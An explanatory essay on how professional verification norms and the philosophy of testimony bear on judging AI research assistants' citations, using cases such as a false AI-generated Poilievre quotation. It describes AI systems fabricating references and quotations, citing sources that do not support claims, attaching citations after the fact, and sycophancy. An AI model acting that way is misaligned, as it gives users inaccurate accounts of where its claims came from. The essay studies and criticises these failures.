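# What professional verification norms imply for evaluating AI research assistants' citations

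## What is an AI research assistant's citation, and how can it fail?

An AI research assistant is an AI system that answers research questions in prose and cites sources for its answers. The term covers chatbots with web search and "deep research" agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. The citations are usually links, meant to let readers check the answer. Journalists, lawyers, scholars and analysts now base published work on such answers. Their professions have long had rules for verifying claims, and those rules offer a standard for judging the citations.

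In the spring of 2026, a citation went wrong even though its link was real. On April 14, the *New York Times* published an article about Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney securing a majority government. The article quoted Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre as saying in a March speech that members of his party who had joined Carney's Liberals were "turncoats" who should resign their seats that night and run in a by-election. *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) recounts that a reader who had searched the March speeches without finding the remark wrote to the reporter the next day on the social network Bluesky. The newspaper corrected the article on May 1.

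Tobitt (2026) reproduces the editors' note in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such incidents at the trade publication Press Gazette. According to the note, the remark was an AI-generated "summary of his views about Canadian politics" that the tool had "rendered as a quotation", and the reporter should have checked it. The corrected article instead quotes an April speech in which Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to throw out a member who switches parties. He did not use the word "turncoats" in that speech, according to a further line of the note that the software developer Willison (2026) posted. Compared with the speech, the false quotation changed both the tone and the substance, turning a proposal to give voters a new power into a demand for immediate resignations.

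A *Times* spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks. The tool, which the newspaper would not name, returned links to a video of a speech, along with "purported transcribed quotes" from it. The reporter could have checked the quotes against the video but printed them without doing so.

### How an assistant produces a cited answer

Google's developer guide to web search for its Gemini models describes the usual sequence. The model first assesses whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it generates one or more queries, runs them, processes the results and writes a response that combines them. The response comes with annotations, each of which links a passage, marked by the positions of its first and last characters, to a web address.

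OpenAI's equivalent guide lists three actions its models can take: searching, opening a page and looking for something within a page. It adds that a model may skip the search, depending on the question, and that it often consults more pages than it cites.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and developers can set how much of the search results reaches it, so a sentence in the answer may rest on an extract or summary rather than the full page. Deep research agents add more layers of compression. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes three open-source systems in which a searcher component condenses web pages, a researcher component turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The paper compares this process to a game of telephone, since both the content and the citations can change at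 each handover.

Systems also differ in when they add citations. Some generate the reference marker as part of the sentence. Others select passages first and write only from those, and still others finish the text before a separate module looks for sources that support it, according to *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a late step of this kind, in which a dedicated "CitationAgent" goes through the documents and the report after the research is complete to find where citations belong.

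A model can also write references without searching. It then generates a reference as it does any other text, by predicting a likely author, title, journal and year from patterns in its training data. The result may match a real paper, especially a famous one, but the model hasn't looked the paper up. Access to a database reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model can still corrupt names and titles while processing search results. A reference generated from memory can look exactly like one found by searching.

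The usual unit for judging citations is the claim-citation pair, which is one statement in an answer together with one source cited for it. Google's guide gives the example of an answer about who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. One sentence states that Spain beat England 2–1 in the final and links to the broadcaster Al Jazeera. The next states that this was Spain's record fourth title and links to UEFA, which organizes the tournament. These are two pairs, and either could fail without the other failing. A single sentence with three links would make three pairs.

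A citation is faithful if its claim and source meet two conditions and any words in quotation marks match the source exactly. The first condition is existence, meaning that the source is real and a reader can find it. The second is support, meaning that the source, read on its own, backs the claim as worded. A false claim can still have a faithful citation if the source contains the same mistake. A correct answer can also have incomplete citations, and *Citation Failure* (2025) distinguishes this from a wrong answer.

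### The ways a citation can fail

Suppose an assistant writes that free bus travel cut car journeys in the town of Eastmere by 12 percent, and links to an evaluation by the town's transport authority. The town, the figure and the evaluation are imaginary.

The evaluation may not exist. In that case the assistant has made up a plausible title and web address, and the link leads to an error page. Real pages also disappear, so an error page alone does not prove invention. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separates the two cases by using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. It classes a dead link as stale if the archive has a copy and as hallucinated if it does not. The archive is incomplete, so a missing copy is good evidence of invention but not proof.

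A citation can also be partly invented. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated references that reviewers missed at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Some mix true and false details, such as real authors credited with a paper they never wrote. A working link makes these harder to catch, since a reviewer who clicks and sees a real paper may not compare its title and authors with the reference.

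The evaluation may also exist but not support the claim. It might cover punctuality and passenger numbers but not cars. The link works, the publisher is correct and the topic is close, so only someone who reads the document will notice. Software that compares references with bibliographic databases cannot detect this, as *SemanticCite* (2025) notes, because it checks whether a reference is real, not whether the writer has described it accurately.

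A citation is harder to judge when the source supports a weaker claim. Suppose the evaluation found that, among residents who took up the free pass, car journeys were 12 percent lower than in the year before. The assistant has extended a result about pass-holders to the whole town, and the word "cut" presents a before-and-after difference as an effect of the policy. A hurried check could easily miss both errors because the number matches. *SemanticCite* argues for separating partial support from no support because they call for different remedies. Here the writer can narrow the sentence and keep the source, whereas a writer with no support has to find another source or drop the claim.

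A quotation can be false even when the same wording might pass as a loose paraphrase. For example, if the authority's director wrote of "encouraging results for air quality" and the assistant quotes the director as hailing "a triumph for clean air", the quotation is false because the director did not use those words. Newsrooms therefore hold quotations to a stricter rule than paraphrases. The Poilievre case is an example of a false quotation, and Tobitt lists others with different causes. A reporter at the technology site Ars Technica pasted a software engineer's blog post into ChatGPT, ended up with a paraphrase of it in his notes, and published the paraphrase as the engineer's words. At the Danish newspaper Berlingske, a tool was supposed to summarize expert quotations from an earlier article, but the input did not include the article and the tool made up quotations.

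The link may also lead to a copy or a second-hand report, such as a news site's rewrite of the transport authority's press release. This page exists and contains the 12 percent figure, so the pair passes both conditions. But if the news site left out the restriction to pass-holders, anyone who relies on it will miss that restriction too. The citation lacks provenance, the traceable path from a claim back through every intermediate step to its original source. An assistant can also accurately report a source that does not suit the question. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of models with web search, therefore scores fidelity and suitability separately. Its examples include a commercial probiotic blog cited as medical evidence.

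The last failure is not visible on the page. The assistant may have produced the 12 percent figure from its training data, or taken it from some other page, and then cited the evaluation because it looked like a match. This is an after-the-fact citation, because the assistant did not draw the claim from the source, even if the source supports it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this behavior post-rationalization. The paper uses "faithfulness" in a narrower sense than the one above, to mean that a model actually relied on the document it cites. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes from documents found by a search.

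In a small demonstration in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a model five passages and asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into another passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film, and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available. The test shows that surface wording can change which source a model cites. It is weaker evidence about where the answer came from, because the altered passage now contained part of it.

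van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model instead. They ran the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the two runs, and measured which swaps made a citation more or less likely. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors, which suggests that answering and citing can be partly separate processes. Both experiments used small open models and short factual questions, so they show that the failure is possible without showing how a current commercial assistant behaves.

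A user who opens the Eastmere evaluation and finds the 12 percent figure has lost nothing on that one claim. But a process that attaches whatever looks similar will also do so when the similar document does not support the claim, and it hides the figure's real origin, which may be an outdated or unreliable page. The problem does not depend on when the link is added. A separate citation step at the end can correctly identify the passage that the writing step used, and a marker generated in mid-sentence can point to a passage that played no part.

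### Why an error costs a professional more

A professional user uses the assistant's answer in work they are answerable for, such as an article, a court brief, a paper or a report. A casual reader who saw the Poilievre quotation in a chatbot's answer would have come away with one false belief. The *Times* published it under its own name, and its readers had good reason to assume that someone had checked it. Cyca argues that by the time of the correction, most of the people who would ever see the article had already read the false version. A misquotation also harms the person misquoted.

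The penalties can be heavy. Rao and colleagues mention *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a court sanctioned a New York attorney for a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. They also mention a paper that its authors withdrew from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, after reviewers spotted AI-generated references. Ars Technica fired its reporter. The publisher Mediahuis suspended Peter Vandermeersch, the former head of its Irish business, from a fellowship after he published invented quotations on his blog. He had worked from AI summaries of reports, which he said he had trusted to be accurate.

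A patient who acts on a wrong medical answer may suffer more than any journalist, and van Dort and Heuss point out that the promise of verification matters most to people who lack the expertise to assess a document themselves. Professionals usually have that expertise, which is partly why others hold them responsible for checking a claim by opening its source or consulting another. Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's wrong output when a feasible check would have revealed the error. The *Times* note describes the reporter's mistake in much the same terms and holds the reporter responsible.

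## What must journalists check before they publish a claim?

The *Times* reporter who printed the false Poilievre quotation skipped a check that newsrooms expected long before AI tools existed. Many news organizations put such expectations in writing. The April 2008 edition of the Reuters *Handbook of Journalism* runs to more than 500 pages. Its editors describe it as a set of guiding principles rather than rigid rules, but the passages on sources and quotations are specific enough to test a story against.

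### Sources and attribution

Reuters ranks sources largely by how close they are to the event. The best source is a Reuters journalist or camera on the scene, followed by a named source and finally a source whose name the agency cannot publish. Among unnamed sources, a person with real authority over the matter ranks above a spokesperson. That authority is limited to the person's field, so a foreign minister is an authoritative source on foreign policy but not necessarily on finance. Reuters' later *Standards & Values* softens the ranking a little. The agency's own journalist is now "generally" the best source, and a named source is preferable "in most circumstances".

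Under the 2008 handbook, reporters must give a source for every statement unless it is an established fact, is clearly in the public domain (court documents, for example) or describes something they saw themselves. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, has a slightly different rule. Its *When is it ok to use anonymous sources* requires AP journalists to attribute any disputable fact that they did not witness, gather or confirm themselves. The attribution belongs in the sentence where the fact first appears.

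Naming a source helps readers judge a claim, but Reuters still expects its staff to check and balance what the source tells them. When Reuters repeats another outlet's report, known as a "pickup", it names the outlet, tries to confirm the report and tells readers if it could not. If the report is moving a market, Reuters may write about it before confirming it, but only once a Reuters journalist has seen, heard or read the report. A trader's description is not enough, because the trader may be wrong about what the report contained or who published it. A reporter who has read only an AI assistant's summary of an article is in much the same position as one who has only heard about it from a trader.

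Reuters and AP are both wary of claims that rest on one anonymous source. Reuters normally wants two or three. A single source must be a policymaker or participant with first-hand knowledge, or an official representative speaking on background. A supervisor must approve the story, and the approval goes on the copy so that later editors can see it. AP also requires a manager's approval for anonymous material, which must be information rather than opinion, vital to the report and unobtainable on other terms. AP routinely asks for more than one independent source, though in an earlier statement, from 2006, it allowed a rare exception for an authoritative figure whose information is so detailed that its accuracy is beyond question.

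Counting sources only helps if they are independent. *Sourcing and Record Keeping*, a chapter of a guide for fact-checkers, recommends primary sources, meaning first-hand evidence such as recordings, transcripts and official documents. A checker who must rely on secondary sources should find at least three. If these are newspaper articles, they should come from different journalists who appear to have done their own research, since one agency story can appear on dozens of sites. An assistant that cites three links for a sentence may therefore have found only one source. The chapter adds that the same article can be primary or secondary depending on the claim. An article about an event is a primary source for the fact that the newspaper covered it, but a secondary source for what happened there.

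British broadcasters work to a more flexible standard. Ofcom's *BBC News at Six, BBC 1, 26 February 2021, 1800* (2022), the UK media regulator's investigation of one bulletin, cites the rule that broadcasters must report news "with due accuracy". The BBC's Editorial Guidelines use the same phrase and define "due" as adequate and appropriate to the kind of program, its subject and what the audience expects. The 2019 edition asked journalists to gather information first-hand where they could, or else to speak to first-hand sources and corroborate what those sources said. It also asked them to be reluctant to rely on a single source, to attribute claims they could not corroborate and to be open about what they did not know.

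A new edition of the BBC's guidelines took effect on September 1, 2025. According to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*, the BBC moved the section on impartiality ahead of the one on accuracy. The accuracy section now includes a part on AI that requires human oversight and editorial approval wherever programs use the technology.

### Quotations, doubts and corrections

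Reuters calls quotations "sacrosanct". A reporter may delete a redundant word or clause if the sense stays the same, and may sometimes correct a grammatical slip, but may not reword a phrase. The usual remedy for a clumsy quotation is to paraphrase it without quotation marks.

The agency also warns about quotations that have been translated into another language and back. Suppose a French politician gives an interview to an American newspaper, which prints it in English. A reporter who translates the quotations back into French will almost certainly not reproduce the politician's exact words, so Reuters advises using fewer quotations and more reported speech. The false Poilievre quotation arose in a similar way. A journalist can't recover someone's exact words from a paraphrase and has to go back to the recording or transcript.

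Reuters tells its staff to be explicit about what they don't know. It discourages the phrase "it was not known", which often means only that the reporter does not know. The 2008 handbook calls it ridiculous to write that it was not known who committed a robbery, since the robber presumably knows. The reporter should instead write that the police said they did not know. Reuters also normally tries to establish whether a rumor is true before reporting it. In exceptional cases, when a market is moving violently, it may publish first, but it must state in the story that it is still checking.

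Reuters corrects published errors promptly and clearly, and its 2008 handbook forbids burying the correction in a later version of the story. Under Ofcom's code, broadcasters should normally acknowledge and correct significant mistakes on air quickly.

### How a magazine checks a story

According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), in most newsrooms only the reporters who wrote a story check it, and the legal department has the last word. Some magazines have someone else do the checking. This usually begins when the writer hands over a nearly finished draft with notes showing where each piece of information came from, along with recordings, documents and contact details.

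The checker first reads the whole piece to understand it, then goes through it again and marks every verifiable statement. Rolzhausen (2023), in *Word by Word, Line by Line*, describes doing this at *The Atlantic* with a red pencil, and with a red marker for passages that carry legal risk. She also asks the author what worries them most. Checkers mark names, dates and numbers, but also generalizations and anything they think they already know, because memory is a common source of error. Peter Canby, who ran *The New Yorker*'s checking department, explained in the *Columbia Journalism Review* that the magazine also checks poems, cartoons and the table of contents.

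Next, the checker compares each marked statement with its source. In Canby's example, the writer John McPhee relies on a US Geological Survey report, and the checker has to make sure he read it correctly. For an assistant's citation, this is the test of whether the source supports the claim. Checkers also learn which sources deserve little trust. The New Yorker tells new checkers to be careful with books, because publishers tend not to check them, but to use the endnotes to find the original material.

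The checker then contacts the people in the story. *The New Yorker*'s checkers speak to almost all of a writer's sources, but they don't read quotations aloud or ask for approval. *The Atlantic* does review quotations with the people quoted. A source's objection doesn't block publication, but the checker must be satisfied that the quotation is accurate, correctly attributed and presented in fair context. Reuters never lets sources vet a story, although a reporter may go back to a source to confirm a quotation or a fact. All three organizations try to catch mistakes without giving sources a chance to withdraw remarks they regret.

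Finally, the checker reports each problem to the writer or editor, with the evidence and a suggested replacement, and records who accepted or rejected it. The magazine keeps the marked-up draft and the supporting material. *Sourcing and Record Keeping* recommends storing them for at least as long as someone could sue. At Reuters, where reporters do most of the checking, staff should keep notes and recordings for at least two years. They should also write from a copy of their interview notes, because typing a story over the original destroys the evidence of what the source said.

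Rolzhausen shows how this procedure affected one sentence in Graeme Wood's 2015 feature about the Islamic State, or ISIS. One of Wood's main sources was Musa Cerantonio, an Australian known for guiding foreigners to the group. Wood had written that, according to Cerantonio's friends, ISIS's leaders had an obligation to declare a caliphate. The sentence contains at least two things to check: who said this and whether the group's supporters believed it.

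Rolzhausen asked Cerantonio about the friends. He replied that the person was someone he communicated with in chat rooms, not a friend. Wood realized whom he meant, and they changed the attribution to "a Western convert within the group's ranks" whom Cerantonio had described as "something of a leader". The new wording is more precise about how close the source was to the group, as Reuters asks its own reporters to be when they cannot name a source.

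To check the belief itself, Rolzhausen consulted two other people who appear in the article, a British preacher who supported ISIS and a Princeton scholar of its ideology. Both thought the same paragraph went too far in stating that leaders who failed to appoint a caliphate would "remove themselves from Islam". Cerantonio had originally said this to Wood, but he took a milder position when Rolzhausen asked him directly.

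Comparing that phrase with Wood's interview notes would probably not have exposed the problem, because Cerantonio did say it, and a citation to the interview would have been faithful. Rolzhausen found the problem because she also checked whether the claim was correct. Professional checking therefore requires more than faithful citation, but it can't start without it, because a checker who doesn't know where a claim came from can't contact the source.

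### How much of this is ritual?

In *The Elements of Journalism* (2001), Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel argue that a "discipline of verification" separates journalism from entertainment, propaganda, fiction and art. They say objectivity originally described a journalist's method, not the journalist. Reporters have biases like anyone else, so they need a consistent and open way of testing information. Kovach and Rosenstiel propose that journalists add nothing that was not there, never deceive the audience, are as transparent as possible about their methods and motives, rely on their own original reporting, and stay humble about what they know. Transparency lets readers judge the evidence for themselves.

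The sociologist Gaye Tuchman argued in *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972) that newspaper reporters follow routines, such as presenting both sides and putting other people's opinions in quotation marks, partly to protect themselves from libel suits and criticism by their superiors. For example, a reporter who writes that a senator called a program wasteful can prove that the senator said so without finding out whether the program is wasteful, so the reader doesn't find out either.

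Tuchman's objection applies with some force to AI research assistants, because a link after every sentence makes a text look checked even if it wasn't. Kovach and Rosenstiel have a partial answer, since an open method at least lets readers discover that a routine is empty. But readers have to follow the links to find this out, and a professional who treats the presence of links as proof of verification is performing the ritual without checking the claims.

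For *Verification as a Strategic Ritual* (2013), Ivor Shapiro and colleagues interviewed 28 Canadian newspaper journalists about how they had made sure particular stories were accurate. The journalists took great care over small, definite facts, such as the spelling of a name, but were not as consistent about less definite statements. The interviews covered only what the journalists remembered and chose to describe, so their actual practice may have been less careful.

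Small details are appealing to check partly because they are easy to check, but getting them right does not show that the larger claims are sound. An old defense of checking them is that readers who see a publication get the details right will trust it on larger matters. CJR's *Rise and fall of fact checking* is skeptical and repeats a newsroom story about a magazine checker in the Middle East. His editor waited for his facts until the deadline, then rewrote the article so that it no longer needed them. A week later a telegram arrived from jail. Police had arrested the checker for measuring the wall outside King Farouk's palace, and he had just finished counting the 38,522 names in a regional *Who's Who*.

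Daily reporters also check selectively. In *The When, Why, How and So-What of Verifications* (2019), Aviv Barnoy and Zvi Reich asked Israeli reporters to reconstruct how they had put together recent stories. The reporters had tried to confirm some of what they were told and accepted the rest, partly because they trusted the person who had supplied it.

Journalists who don't verify every word aren't necessarily careless. A reporter on a daily deadline cannot repeat a magazine's procedure, and Reuters advises weighing an anonymous source's track record, position and motive. Comparing AI tools with a newsroom that checks everything would therefore be misleading. The written rules are better understood as what journalists believe they owe readers and what they expect to answer for when a story is wrong.

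### The same problem in other professions

Lawyers call their version of this work cite-checking. At American law reviews, students open every source, confirm that it exists, compare quotations word for word and decide whether the source supports the sentence that cites it. In court filings, a lawyer also has to make sure that no later decision has overturned the one they cite. American legal citations also show how directly a source supports a claim. Under the *Bluebook*, the standard citation manual, a case cited without an introductory word directly states the claim. The word "see" before the citation means that the claim follows from the case but the court did not state it directly. The links in an AI assistant's answer usually don't show this difference.

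Scholars rely more than journalists do on the author to check a claim. References let readers trace a claim, and a writer who hasn't read the original should cite the work where they found the claim, using a phrase such as "as cited in". Peer reviewers judge the argument and methods but seldom open every reference, which helps explain how fabricated references got past reviewers at NeurIPS.

Intelligence analysts often cannot identify a source to their readers, so they describe it instead. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainties, and separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. A companion directive, 206, sets out how to cite and describe sources. NATO countries also use a two-part grade, with a letter for the reliability of the source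 and a number for the credibility of the information. An implausible report from a source with a good record can therefore receive a good letter but a poor number.

Journalists, lawyers, scholars and intelligence analysts share these norms, with some differences:

- They go back to the original source where they can. Readers of intelligence reports often can't do so themselves and depend on the analyst's description.
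- They keep a claim within what the source supports, and quote exactly. Lawyers have a formal way to show that the support is indirect.
- They tell readers where information came from. Lawyers and scholars give enough detail for a reader to find the document, while journalists and analysts may withhold a name if they describe the source.
- They look for independent confirmation when the evidence is weak. This matters most in journalism and intelligence; in law, one binding decision can be enough.
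- They disclose doubt. Intelligence analysts have the most formal rules for this, and journalists mostly rely on plain wording and attribution.
- They hold the person or organization that issues the work responsible for it, including any part that came from someone else or from an AI tool.

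## When is it reasonable to believe what one is told, and does the answer cover AI?

The Israeli reporters who accepted part of what they heard because they trusted the speaker were doing what everyone does. People know their own date of birth, the population of Brazil and most of history only because someone told them. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for anything told in speech or writing, not just statements in court. They disagree about what makes it reasonable to believe testimony, and an AI assistant's citations would serve quite different purposes depending on the answer.

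### Why believe a speaker at all?

Reductionists think that a listener needs independent grounds for trusting a speaker, such as observation or past experience. David Hume gave the classic version in his 1748 essay on miracles, where he argued that we believe witnesses because we have found that reports usually match the facts, and that we should believe them less when the reported event is improbable. The contemporary philosopher Elizabeth Fricker argues that an adult listener need not show that people in general are reliable, but should watch for signs that this speaker is sincere and competent on this subject. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, define reductionism by two conditions. The listener must have positive reasons, that do not themselves come from testimony, to think the speaker reliable, and must have no evidence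 that the statement is false or improbable.

The usual objection is that nobody has enough first-hand evidence. C. A. J. Coady pointed out in *Testimony* (1992) that most of the "experience" Hume appealed to was other people's, which he knew only from their reports. A child who had to verify adults before believing them could never start learning from them. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) replies in part that young children mostly hear people talk about things in plain view, such as the cat or the toy under the piano, and can see that the speaker is looking at those things too. They can therefore learn from their own experience that people tend to talk about what they are in a position to know. Goldman offers this only as a suggestion, and it answers the problem about the child better than it answers Coady's charge of circularity. Fricker's local version is easier to defend, because it lets adults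 take much background knowledge for granted.

For a reductionist, citations are useful as evidence of an assistant's reliability. If a user opens 20 of an assistant's citations on transport policy and finds that 19 support the claims they are attached to, the user has an independent reason to trust the next one on the same subject. The reason is modest, since 19 out of 20 is statistically compatible with a true rate of only about 75 percent. A link that nobody has opened provides almost no evidence, because assistants that invent sources also provide links.

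Anti-reductionists hold that people have a default right to believe what they are told. Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, held that nature gave humans a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe others, and he compared trust in testimony to trust in the senses. Tyler Burge's modern version, the "Acceptance Principle", which Goldman quotes, entitles a person to accept any intelligible statement that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge reasons that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source and that rational sources are generally a guide to the truth, so he does not rest the entitlement on experience.

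Critics, including Fricker, reply that this licenses gullibility. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and color of each passing car. Believing the descriptions seems reasonable until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Burge can answer that the default right is only a starting point, and that the blindfold is a defeater, a reason that cancels it. Goldman accepts that answer but notes how much then depends on evidence about the speaker. The default right also doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, since a listener can't be entitled to believe both.

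On this view, a user may accept an assistant's claim unless something counts against it. Some of these defeaters are visible in the citation, such as a dead link or a source on a different subject, but the worst are invisible until someone opens the source. For example, a reader cannot tell from the sentence about Eastmere's car journeys that the 12 percent applied only to pass-holders. An assistant that answers from memory and then adds a matching link also resembles the blindfolded speaker, but the link makes the answer look as if it came from the source. Anyone who knows that assistants sometimes do this has a reason to doubt their answers before reading them.

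Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman argue that the reason to believe what one is told comes from the relationship between speaker and listener. According to their assurance view, a person who tells someone something gives their word and takes responsibility for its truth. The listener therefore has more than a piece of evidence like a footprint.

Taking responsibility for a statement does not make it true, however, and liars offer assurances too. An eavesdropper may also learn as much as the person being addressed, although the speaker has assured only that person. Defenders reply that the eavesdropper gains evidence but no right to complain if the statement is false, or to refer a challenge back to the speaker. Moran adds that an assurance counts only if the speaker is in a position to give it. Both replies are fair, but they imply that the speaker's knowledge matters as well as the assurance.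 Álvarez and Espinosa look for a solution in the work of Paul Faulkner, who argues that people are more likely to be honest when they know others depend on them and would lose their reputation by lying, so a listener who trusts them has some evidence for doing so.

On the assurance view, a citation identifies someone who can be held responsible for a claim. If an assistant reports the Eastmere result as the transport authority stated it, a reader who doubts the figure can take it up with the authority. If the assistant extends the result to the whole town, nobody has vouched for that claim. The false Poilievre quotation was worse because it made him appear responsible for words he had never said.

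### Choosing which expert to trust

Checking a source rarely ends a reader's dependence on other people. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that a layperson with no evidence for a claim can still have a good reason to believe it, namely that an expert has the evidence. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) recounts how Hardwig noticed that he believed many things for which he had no evidence. He could imagine collecting it in some cases, but life was too short and the world too large. Scientists are in the same position, and one of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. A journalist who opens such a paper can confirm that it contains the result an AI assistant reported, but must still take the physicists' word for the result.

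Hardwig calls this trust "blind", or in one place at least partially blind. Goldman objects that blind trust sounds like trust without justification, and asks how a novice could sensibly choose between two experts who disagree. He proposes five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how qualified judges rate them (including through credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. An AI assistant can appear to offer most of this evidence without the reliability that makes it informative.

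Arguments are the easiest evidence of expertise to imitate. Goldman says a novice usually can't assess an expert's premises but can notice when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. He warns that this may only reflect skill in debate. A language model can write a smooth rebuttal to any objection, and an equally smooth one for the opposing side, so its fluency is very weak evidence of which side is right.

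An assistant can imitate agreement nearly as easily, by putting several links after a sentence. Goldman argues that the number of people who agree means little if they all follow one guru uncritically. David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general. For example, a follower who chose the guru with some care seems to add a little support. But three news sites that reprint one press release haven't judged its accuracy even to that extent, and three answers from the same assistant are not three independent sources.

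An AI assistant has no degree or license, although its maker may advertise its exam scores. It relies instead on the credentials of the sources it cites. This is legitimate if the citation represents the source accurately, since the journal or public authority does stand behind the result. If the source does not support the claim, citing it is worse than citing nothing, especially for users who treat a trusted outlet's name as proof.

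It is difficult to tell what interests lie behind an assistant's claims, because its prose tends to sound neutral whatever sources it relies on. The probiotic company had something to sell, but a summary of its blog need not sound like an advertisement. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) also mentions sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Users have difficulty noticing a bias toward their own opinions.

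A track record is harder to fake, because it depends on what happened after earlier answers. Goldman explains how a novice can use one even in a technical field. Only an astronomer can tell beforehand whether an eclipse prediction is sound, but anyone can see on the day whether it was right. Similarly, most readers can't judge whether free buses reduce traffic, but they can check whether the Eastmere evaluation found that they do. Goldman calls knowledge of what a field's literature contains "weak expertise", and an assistant that cites sources faithfully can offer it. A good record of reporting sources accurately doesn't guarantee that the sources are right.

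Some philosophers doubt that novices can do even this much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that assessing the reliability of rival experts won't reliably lead people to better justified judgments, and its author thinks that settling the question for oneself is even less promising. Bell notes that the same problem arises when two AI systems disagree, a case the philosopher Rico Hauswald has described. With citations, the user can at least compare the systems' sources as well. If one assistant relies on the evaluation and the other on a rewritten press release, the disagreement may be about pass-holders.

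### Can a chatbot testify?

The discussion so far assumes that one can believe or disbelieve an assistant. Many philosophers reserve testimony for people, on the grounds that only people intend to inform, answer for what they say or deserve trust in the full sense. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, take a middle position. They ask why a gate announcement at an airport should count as an assertion when an employee reads it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn the same thing in the same way. They call the computer's version quasi-testimony. For output to qualify, the designers must have built the machine to produce output that seems sufficiently like testimony to people, and the output must conform to a norm sufficiently like the one that would govern a human speaker in that setting.

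The philosopher Sanford Goldberg raises a difficulty about who vouches for a particular claim. When Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open, she vouches for that claim, but when Sam takes his daughter's temperature, the thermometer's makers may vouch for the device in general but not for the reading of 38.2°C. Freiman and Miller answer with a story about a police constable who wants to know how his wife, Betty, is doing. His question reaches her through a paperboy, a woman on a balcony and a neighbor, and her answer, "I'm fine," comes back the same way. Everyone who relays the message is responsible only for passing it on accurately, even though they are all human speakers.

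The story fits an assistant that cites sources well, perhaps better than it fits the thermometer. The paperboy needn't know anything about Betty's health, but he must not change "fine" to "fully recovered", and Betty must exist. An assistant meets that standard when it reports one source accurately, but not when it combines six sources into a conclusion none of them states. It is then no longer relaying a message, and if the constable traced the claim back, he would find nobody who had said it.

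Freiman and Miller also listed four differences between human and machine assertion: machines were not playful, could not speak outside the context they were scripted for, made different kinds of errors and had no moral worth. Chatbots now make unscripted statements on almost any subject, which removes much of the second difference. Freiman and Miller expected that such changes might force them to rethink the concept.

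Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, take a stricter view. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means committing oneself to defend it and to act accordingly. Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things. An observer can infer that something red is nearby, but the parrot has not claimed anything and can't be asked for its reasons. Sparrow and Flenady think the same is true of AI output. It can justify a belief only where a person vouches for it, and someone who answers a challenge with "the machine said so" has given an excuse rather than a justification. The person vouching need not understand how the machine works. It may be enough that someone whose judgment others respect has watched it perform reliably over time.

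A faithful citation partly meets this demand, because a human author has vouched for the claim in the source. But the author has not vouched for the assistant's decision to cite that study and leave out two others that found the opposite. Someone must also vouch for that selection, and a professional who publishes the answer does so.

Other philosophers are more willing to treat machines as speakers. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends AI testimony and considers the "quasi" unnecessary. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find both the case for chatbot assertion and the objections to it weighty. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, suggests that people disagree because they hold different conceptions of assertion, which machine utterances satisfy to different degrees. Bell proposes to set the conceptual question aside and reason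 about AI systems as if they were testifiers, much as scientists use a model that resembles its target only in some respects. That seems the most practical course for someone judging citations, as long as they remember that an AI system does not bear responsibility for what it says as a human source does.

### A reading, a report or something else?

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that an assistant's answer is neither testimony nor an instrument reading. Accounts of testimony deal with sentences but assume a human speaker. Those of instruments cover gauges and indicator lights, which depend on the reliability of the device and the user's eyes, and offer little on sentences. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, in which the source is not human and the content comes in ordinary language.

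A year later, in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) set out three conditions for what he now called AI-testimony. The output must state or imply a proposition, an AI must have generated it without direct human involvement, and receiving it must feel similar to hearing from a person. A virtual assistant's report of vaccination figures from a World Health Organization dashboard qualifies, but a phone's reading of a text message from Freiman's brother does not, because the testimony is the brother's. Freiman holds the people and institutions behind the system responsible for such output, though he leaves open how they share that responsibility.

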